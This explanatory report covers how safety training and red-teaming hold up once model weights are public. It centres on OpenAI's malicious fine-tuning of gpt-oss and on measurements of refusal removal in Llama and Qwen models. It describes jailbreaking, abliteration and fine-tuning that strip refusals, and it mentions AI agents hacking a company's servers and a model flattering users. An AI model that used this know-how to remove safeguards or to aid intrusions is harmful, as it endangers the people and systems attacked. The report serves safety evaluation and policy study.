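# Whether safety training and red-teaming before release can stop open-weight and fine-tuned models from producing offensive cyber code

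## What safety training and red-teaming do, and what changes when weights are public

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write software, including harmful software. Developers take two main precautions before release. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, to find its weaknesses. Both precautions apply to the model as its developer releases it. Many developers now publish their models as files that anyone can download and alter, and it is not obvious how much protection either precaution gives after that. Computer security is a particularly hard case because attackers and defenders want much the same code.

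### Weights and refusals

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as billions of parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows. Anyone can download, run, modify and redistribute the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls.

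Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so open-weight does not mean open source. Publishing the weights still has large benefits. Researchers can study the model, small firms can adapt it without paying to train their own, and hospitals or banks can run it without sending private data to anyone else.

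A model trained only on large amounts of text does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Developers train it to refuse in a later round. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. If raters score a polite refusal above an answer containing ransomware, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Most leading developers also use adversarial training, in which they write inputs designed to make the model fail and then train it to handle them.

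Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests makes harmful answers unlikely, but it does not necessarily erase what the model would need to produce them. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of programming.

### Capability and refusal are separate questions

What a model can do and what it will agree to do are therefore different things, and a test of one says little about the other. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They score a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with multiple-choice questions, which are harmless enough in themselves that models rarely refuse them. Where a model does refuse, the toolkit can still read off which of the four answer letters has the highest probability. A separate set of openly harmful requests shows how often the model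 complies. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for usable danger:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

In an invented example, a model answers 60 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests. Multiplying these rates gives a score of 0.03. If someone raises its compliance to 95 per cent, the score becomes 0.57, although the model has learned nothing new. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the safety gap. The measure is crude, since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from breaking into a network, and random guessing earns a quarter of the marks. They chose it because they knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

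A developer worried about a capable model can train it to refuse more requests or try to make it less capable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the measures. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Even if they are accurate, the reduction is modest, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor.

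Part of the difficulty may be that general programming skill includes a good deal of hacking skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. The remaining option is to withhold the weights. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba did so with the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series.

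### What counts as offensive cyber code

Offensive cyber code varies widely in how hard it is to write. Phishing scripts, which send or host messages that trick people into handing over passwords, are among the easiest. Malware, such as ransomware or spyware, is software built to damage, disrupt or gain unauthorised access to a computer. An exploit is more specialised. It uses one vulnerability, or weakness in a program, to make that program do something its owner never intended, and writing one that works usually requires a close understanding of the target.

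Multi-step attacks, which join such pieces together, are the hardest of all. In the usual sequence, according to Bengio and colleagues, the attacker surveys possible targets, finds a way in, exploits it, maintains access, and then steals data or destroys systems. For some time, AI systems struggled with long sequences because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in the operation or failed to recover from simple errors. They have improved quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, but by November Ding and Anderson were describing a spate of autonomous cyberattacks linked to AI products.

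Almost everything in this list has a defensive use. A program that scans a network for unpatched machines is as useful to an administrator as to an intruder. Security staff write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a repair has fixed it, and they take malware apart to learn what it did. Attackers and defenders may use identical code, so the difference is who runs it, on whose computers and with what permission, which can seldom be established from a request to a chatbot.

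Refusals therefore also hinder defenders. CBS News reports that after agents run by OpenAI hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, the company used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubted the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

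The developer of a closed model can partly control who uses it by checking who its customers are. Anthropic, for instance, gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, for defensive work. A developer that releases a model for public download can't do this, because everyone gets the same file.

### How testers measure the danger

Capture-the-flag challenges are one of two kinds of exercise often used to test cyber capability. Each is a self-contained security puzzle in which the contestant must get past a defence or find hidden information (the "flag"). Security professionals have long trained on these puzzles, and scoring is simple because the contestant either produces the flag or does not. Difficulty varies widely. Bengio and colleagues cite one AI system that placed in the top 3 per cent of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in the professional-level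 PlaidCTF.

Even a hard puzzle tests one skill at a time. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, comes closer to a real intrusion because the model has to work through several linked stages of an attack. Testers record how far it gets.

Results from either exercise depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside groups have reportedly built harnesses that drew greater cyber capability from some models than pre-release tests had found. Scores can also overstate capability if the test questions were in the training data. A model that refuses the test tasks scores zero whatever its skill, so measuring its capability requires a version that cooperates.

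Red-teaming can also test a model's refusals. Testers rephrase forbidden requests, disguise their purpose or break them into innocent-looking parts, and count how often the model complies. Getting past refusals through prompts alone is called jailbreaking. Its success rate has been falling as developers improve their defences, though Bengio and colleagues still call the rate relatively high.

The most obvious threat from an open-weight model is that someone will modify it. Testing that only feeds in prompts and reads the replies cannot assess what happens after that, as the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The institute considers worst-case tests, in which the testers themselves retrain the model for harm, a crucial step before any open-weight release. Developers had published little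 testing of this kind by mid-2025. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at what three of them disclosed. Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capability for its Llama models, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. Alibaba reported low compliance with harmful requests for Qwen 2.5, but apparently had tested the model only with its safeguards in place.

### Which safeguards survive a download

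A closed model is protected both by its refusals and by systems that the developer runs outside the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers a host has after release, which are to monitor and rate-limit use, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

| Safeguard | With a closed model | After a download |
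|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines harmful requests | They travel with the file, but its holder can remove them |
| Reduced capability | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | The gap travels with the file; further training may fill it |
| Classifiers | Separate programs block harmful requests and replies | The holder can switch them off or never install them |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing of a copy on someone else's machine |
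| Customer checks and bans | The developer vets users and closes abusive accounts | There is no account to vet or close |
| Patches | One update reaches every user | Holders decide whether to install a new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer ends the service | Existing copies go on working |

The last two rows may matter most. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and could not withdraw, and which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, makes the same point about terrorist misuse, arguing that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what,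 but nobody can recall a published file. For that reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the publication of weights as the critical boundary and argues that it makes every earlier precaution more important.

Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, to generate code that evades antivirus software. A provider can disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account, but not if the attacker runs a capable open-weight model on a private server. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

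"Lost" needs some qualification. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users even if determined ones find another copy. A company that offers an open-weight model to its own customers can restore filters, monitoring and bans, and many have good reason to. The central message of a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on open-weight risks, as summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), is that whoever runs the model now has to supply the controls. That is reasonable advice for a business with honest intentions, but it offers no protection against attackers, who leave the controls out.

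### Fine-tuning and refusal removal

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data. Most of it is ordinary and useful, such as adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Refusal removal is any change to a model's weights that makes it stop refusing, whether by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, without retraining on examples. Removing refusals by direct editing is usually called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

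Removing a model's refusals differs from jailbreaking in that it only has to be done once, which matters for policy. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the attacker has to get past the refusals with each new prompt, and the developer of a closed model can watch for jailbreaks and patch them. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can pass the altered copy to people who could not have made it themselves.

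Two 2023 studies cited by Dombrowski and colleagues, one by Qi and colleagues and the other by Lermen and colleagues, found that small amounts of fine-tuning weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the training data look harmless.

A well-meaning developer may therefore weaken a model's refusals without noticing. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can erode its protections while its performance on ordinary tasks stays intact, so the usual quality checks would not reveal the problem. Researchers are trying to build more tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that better survive changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

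## gpt-oss: OpenAI's test of the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both work through a problem in writing before they answer, and both can use tools such as web search. The larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller runs on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. On the same day OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of how dangerous the larger model might become if misused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested it. They call this malicious fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute considers this kind of worst-case test crucial before an open-weight release, and the study's findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to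 publish the weights.

### Why OpenAI tested a modified model

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates measure only the released version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same reason for testing modified versions, and adds that the company could not recall the weights after release.

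OpenAI also tested the models as released and reported the results in the *Model Card*. The gpt-oss models resisted a standard collection of known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. They did worse than o4-mini when a user tried to override the operator's instructions. On one such test, gpt-oss-120b scored 78 per cent and o4-mini 92 per cent. These figures are useful to a company that wants to build a customer service tool on gpt-oss, but they don't measure how a copy behaves after someone has removed its refusals.

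OpenAI also could not rely on gaps in the model's knowledge. It had filtered some hazardous material out of the training data, but mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Even in biology, the effect was hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss matched o4-mini on both biology and general tests, although it was trained on about half as much biology-related data.

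OpenAI assessed the model under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if its capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any of the three fields. The study tested whether an attacker could get it to High in the first two. The researchers left out self-improvement because the model was not close to High there and they thought further training was unlikely to change that.

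### The two aims of the retraining

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a large computing budget, perhaps millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods.

OpenAI's researchers first set out to stop gpt-oss from refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. Earlier studies had done the same to other open-weight models, but this result is telling because OpenAI had applied its latest safety training to gpt-oss, and its own researchers could undo it without making the model less useful. They published only an outline of the method and did not release the modified weights.

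The second aim was to make the model better at hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty, and gave it a command line, common security software and a web browser. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions, since many solutions to old contests are online, and saw no sign that the model had cheated.

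Ending refusals made a large difference in biology. On a test of detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one passed the human expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. In cybersecurity, ending refusals had no measurable effect. The original gpt-oss treated capture-the-flag puzzles as the exercises they resemble, and it never refused any of the cyber tests.

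The safety gap on these tests was therefore close to zero. This does not show that gpt-oss would write ransomware for anyone who asked, since the puzzles contain no such request. The study provides much evidence of what gpt-oss was able to do, but very little of whether its refusals held back any cyber capability.

### What the cyber tests found

OpenAI used two kinds of final test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The second was a cyber range with four light scenarios and one medium scenario, in which the model had to find its way through an online shop's network. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each scenario, some with only a goal, some with hints about how to reach it, and some with part of the solution already written.

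| Test | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning | Comparison with o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| College-level challenges | No score, since it had trained on them | o3 came first, followed by the unmodified gpt-oss-120b | No cyber comparison |
| Professional-level challenges | Slightly above the unmodified model, but within the margin of error | 3 percentage points below o3 | No cyber comparison |
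| Cyber range without help | 0 per cent | o3 also scored 0 per cent | No cyber comparison |

Neither of OpenAI's two documents reports a model succeeding on the range without hints, but they differ on whether any succeeded with them. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored zero unless it had hints, which implies some success with them. In the model card, OpenAI states that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, so their results are not exactly comparable, which may explain the difference.

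The additional training and browser access improved the model's results only slightly. Ending refusals could not help because the model had not refused. The browser hardly helped. The model did not try to use it in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something that moved the task forward in only 4 per cent. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools before release, so training on a few hundred security puzzles could not add much.

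The researchers also tried other ways of raising the score, such as training the model on solutions from a stronger one and having it choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

Attackers may simply try again, so Wallace and colleagues estimated what persistence could achieve. They fitted this curve to the professional-level results:

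pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how independent the attempts are. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. If the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is 72 per cent. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, the chance is about 31 per cent.

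On the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges, which the researchers call a naive estimate. They think that many attempts could be practical for a well-funded group using its own machines to search open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who must avoid detection on a live network.

### Does the argument for release hold?

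OpenAI's argument addressed both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what already exists. On absolute risk, the most dangerous version its researchers could make scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after the retraining. On marginal risk, the researchers believed that gpt-oss added little danger beyond that of the open models people could already download.

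Both parts depend on the assumption that malicious fine-tuning came near the true worst case. The attempt should be taken seriously because few attackers could match OpenAI's staff, equipment or budget, but a failed attack cannot prove that no attack would work. The researchers list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data were small in scale and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their harness was simple, and other studies had improved results by having one AI system divide the work among several. OpenAI writes in the model card that its cyber scores are probably lower bounds and that better harnesses could raise them substantially. The model failed mostly through poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which a better harness could plausibly fix.

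The evidence that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in cybersecurity is limited. The gap of 3 percentage points is small, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty on some tests spans several points. Both models scored zero on the cyber range, so that test could not rank them. The model card more fairly describes their cyber performance as comparable. This hardly affects the absolute argument, because if o3 was below High, an equally capable model would be too.

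The cyber range provides the best evidence that o3 was below High. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a security professional to solve all five scenarios and most of the puzzles. A model that cannot finish even a light scenario unaided probably lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack alone. The test is weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do by using the model for parts of an attack. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI this way, to remove bottlenecks in their operations.

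o3 is also a flawed reference point because it is a closed model whose use OpenAI can still police, so the same score is more worrying in an open model. For this reason, the researchers gave more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases to how gpt-oss compared with models already available.

In cybersecurity, however, Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their "sole baseline", because OpenAI had judged even its most capable released models to be well below High. They tested three leading open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, on biology alone. In the model card, OpenAI likewise asks only whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of open models in biology.

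The biology results support the relative argument, with some reservations. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests at least one of the others came close to the unmodified version. The comparison also favoured gpt-oss, because the researchers had not retrained the other models or given them the same tools. With both, those models would probably have scored higher, so gpt-oss probably added less danger than the scores suggest.

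None of this applies to hacking, because a model that is ordinary in biology can still be exceptional at computer security. As far as cyber risk was concerned, the case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested almost entirely on the model's low absolute capability. That was a reasonable basis on the evidence available in August 2025, but it supported a narrower claim than the general statement that the release posed little marginal risk.

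### What METR could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method before release: Daniel Kang, a computer scientist; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

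METR's task was to recommend improvements to the tests or to the attempts to draw out dangerous capability. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

Before OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b, METR's reviewers received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions, and gave their advice. After the experiments, METR read the published study to see what had changed. It had reviewed a plan and a trial run on another model, which is useful but falls well short of repeating the experiment.

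METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Most of the urgent ones concerned biology, particularly a test of whether models could spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, so this one was unusually important in deciding whether a model was High. In response, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance, reran all the models and added training data closer to the task. It also described the assumed attacker more clearly and reported more about refusals. None of the six dealt with cybersecurity alone, although METR asked for graphs showing how biology and cyber scores rose with more compute.

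METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's own summary add up to eight. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called highly urgent.

Two of the rejected proposals are relevant to hacking. One was to use a stronger harness in every evaluation, with the model making several attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from using it in all of them. The other was to estimate how much an open model could contribute where a closed one refuses, since an attacker might do most of the work with a better closed model and turn to gpt-oss only for the parts that model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions,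 so the estimate would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is probably true of those questions, but it leaves open how useful gpt-oss would be to such an attacker.

METR's most serious remaining doubt was about what High meant. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed, and the reasons for them. OpenAI answered that it decided holistically, considering test results, possible attacks and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning or the procedure. METR therefore counted this urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, and the other five as implemented.

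The public has even less information about the cybersecurity threshold. Wallace and colleagues write that good scores on their tests would not guarantee that a model had High capability, while poor scores would strongly suggest that it lacked necessary skills. This explains why gpt-oss passed, but outsiders still can't tell what score would have led OpenAI to withhold it.

### How quickly the verdict aged

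OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better on biology. Before OpenAI finished its work, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests and concluded that these newer models were competitive with the modified gpt-oss, which had largely lost its lead.

This exposes a general weakness of marginal-risk arguments, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the danger threshold is 50 points on some scale and the best open model is at 20. If each new release adds 3 points, every developer can truthfully say that it has added little, but the tenth release reaches the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of open releases gradually reaches High or worse without any single large step.

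Open models have advanced considerably since then. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was among the leading open models of mid-2025. By October 2026 the company had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro, and government testers had examined the cyber skills of two other successors to the mid-2025 models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Comparing a new release with the open models of 2025 therefore no longer shows how much it would add to what is already available. This is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss itself, because an attacker who can download a stronger model has less reason to use gpt-oss.

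The absolute capability of gpt-oss, by contrast, may have increased. Its released weights are fixed, but the harnesses, training data and training methods available to someone who wants to modify it can improve. In 2025 the researchers gained nothing by training gpt-oss on solutions from a precursor of o3, but that doesn't show what better solutions from a later model would achieve. The original score reflects how much OpenAI's researchers could improve gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and later attackers do not have to work under the same limits.

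OpenAI has also changed its tests since gpt-oss, which it evaluated with capture-the-flag challenges and a cyber range. For the later GPT-5.2-Codex, it added CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications. The 2025 results for gpt-oss do not show how it would have done on CVE-Bench.

In the version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the researchers concluded that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss was limited. In the original study, they had warned that if AI continued to improve at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and developers would probably need new ways to stop people from retraining them for harmful tasks.

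## Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5: how much cyber capability refusals hold back

OpenAI's tests could not measure how much cyber capability gpt-oss's refusals held back, because the model never refused a capture-the-flag puzzle. In July 2025, a month before gpt-oss was released, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, published measurements on older models, using openly harmful requests. They tested six versions of Meta's Llama 3 and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model as released, then removed its refusals and tested it again.

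### How the study scores danger

The study defines a model's effective dangerous capabilities as its ability to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The researchers estimated this with a danger score, calculated as accuracy × compliance rate. The safety gap is the increase in that score once refusals are removed.

The knowledge test consisted of the cyber questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. One cyber question asks why a Windows account stores its password in one format instead of another, which any system administrator might want to know.

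To measure compliance, the researchers asked each model 516 open-ended questions about cyber attacks, on subjects such as tracking a person's location or disrupting industrial equipment. They had generated the questions with another language model and discarded any that a safety classifier rated harmless. An automated grader then judged whether each reply complied.

A third test measured the quality of the models' written answers, because a modified model might still pick the right letter in a quiz but write poorly, which would make it less useful to an attacker. The researchers asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the replies. The danger score does not include this result.

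The score of a model as released can hide how much it knows. In an invented example, two models both comply with 10 per cent of harmful requests as released and 98 per cent once someone removes their refusals, but the larger answers 60 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the smaller only 35 per cent. As released, they look almost equally harmless, because the larger scores 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 and the smaller about 0.04. With refusals removed, the larger scores 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.59, a gap of 0.53 from its released score, and the smaller scores 0.34, a gap of about 0.3.

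### The cyber results

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals both by fine-tuning and by abliteration. The table shows their abliteration results except for the largest Llama, which they could not abliterate on their hardware, and the smallest Qwen, on which the method failed. Those two rows show fine-tuned versions. The scores are products of the published rates, rounded before subtraction.

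| Model and parameters | Cyber accuracy as released | Compliance, before and after removal | Danger score, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 36% | 3% → 71% | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40% | 3% → 90% | 0.01 → 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46% | 1% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 57% | 12% → 100% | 0.07 → 0.58 | 0.51 |
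| Llama 3.1, 405 billion (fine-tuned) | 62% | 5% → 87% | 0.03 → 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion (fine-tuned) | 34% | 73% → 64% | 0.25 → 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 41% | 58% → 97% | 0.24 → 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 53% | 21% → 100% | 0.11 → 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 61% | 21% → 100% | 0.13 → 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 63% | 21% → 99% | 0.13 → 0.63 | 0.50 |

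The effect is clearest in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The released version refused 99 per cent of the cyber requests and the abliterated version refused almost none, but both had an accuracy of 46 per cent. Neither abliteration nor fine-tuning on harmful examples changed cyber accuracy by more than 2 percentage points in any of the eleven models. Safety training had changed which requests these models would answer but left their knowledge of computer security intact.

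Abliteration also did little damage to ordinary answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 93 per cent on the trivia questions as released and 92 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut its score to 70 per cent, but larger models lost less, and the 405-billion-parameter version fell only from 97 to 92 per cent. Trivia scores are a poor guide to coding ability, so a fine-tuned model could be better or worse at programming than these figures suggest.

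The researchers also retrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama as a well-meaning user might, using only safe replies, many of them explicit refusals. Its compliance with cyber requests rose from 1 per cent to 84 per cent.

### Why the gap widens with size

Since removal barely affects accuracy, the safety gap is roughly

accuracy × (compliance after removal − compliance as released)

If two models refuse equally often and abliteration removes their refusals equally well, the more accurate one has the wider gap. The three largest Qwen models nearly meet these conditions. All three complied with 21 per cent of requests as released and with 99 or 100 per cent after abliteration. Accuracy rose with size from 53 to 63 per cent, and the gap grew from 0.42 to 0.50.

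Knowledge explains less of the trend elsewhere in the table. The smallest Qwen model already complied with nearly three-quarters of harmful requests, so it had few refusals to remove, and fine-tuning lowered its compliance. Larger Qwen models had wider gaps partly because they refused more. More than half of the increase from the 1-billion-parameter to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model came from abliteration removing refusals more completely in the larger one.

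The gap also doesn't grow with every increase in model size. It is 0.51 for both of the largest Llama models in the table, but those two figures come from different methods of removing refusals. When both models are fine-tuned on harmful examples, the gap is 0.39 at 70 billion parameters and 0.51 at 405 billion.

Raw accuracy also understates how much more the large models know, because a model that picks at random gets a quarter of the questions right. If a model guesses whenever it does not know, the share of answers it really knows is

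(accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

By this estimate, knowledge of the answers more than tripled, from about 15 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to about 49 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter version, while accuracy less than doubled.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule. A broader study, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), supports part of their account. It applied one standard form of abliteration to 24 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. All three researchers work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model that would help with authorised attacks.

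Their results on refusals were much less uniform. Some models lost almost all of their refusals and others hardly any. Larger models have more knowledge for refusals to hold back, but size did not predict how many refusals a model lost. Refusals of cybercrime requests fell by an average of only 15.5 percentage points. The researchers made the same limited change to every model, so someone who adapted the method to a single model could probably achieve a much larger drop. Still, the result suggests that trying to remove refusals does not always produce the near-total compliance seen in the altered Llama and Qwen models.

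### What tests of the released version miss

Anyone who tested only the released Qwen models could have picked the wrong one as the most dangerous. On cyber requests, the smallest model scored 0.25 and the largest 0.13, because the smallest rarely refused. With refusals removed, the largest scored 0.63 and the smallest 0.21. Part of the smallest model's score came from lucky guesses. After correcting for these, the two released models scored about the same, at 0.09 and 0.11, which still gave little sign that the largest had roughly four times as much cyber knowledge.

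Tests of the released Llama models would have been falsely reassuring in a different way. None in the table scored above 0.07, and the 405-billion-parameter version scored only 0.03, even though it has far more knowledge of computer security than the smaller ones. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing a model with its safeguards intact gives a misleading estimate of what malicious users could do with an open-weight release.

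Abliteration raised compliance so close to 100 per cent in most of the larger models that their danger scores nearly matched their accuracy. Red-teamers who count refusals therefore learn hardly anything about the worst case for such a model.

Testing a model with its refusals removed does not show how much further training could improve its hacking skills. Dombrowski and colleagues made their models more willing to help but did not train them to hack better, which OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider both willingness and skill. It recommends that they judge an open-weight model by the capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a closed one.

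Developers have not always tested to this standard. Meta tested its programming model, Code World Model, on capture-the-flag challenges and exploit-writing tasks. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rated the overall cyber risk as moderate because the model did no better than other open models. Meta's researchers had not tried malicious fine-tuning, though they acknowledged that a fuller evaluation would include it and planned to add it in future reports. Refusals may have made little difference on these exercises, as with gpt-oss, but the tests did not show how much further training could improve the model's skill.

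### From quiz questions to working exploits

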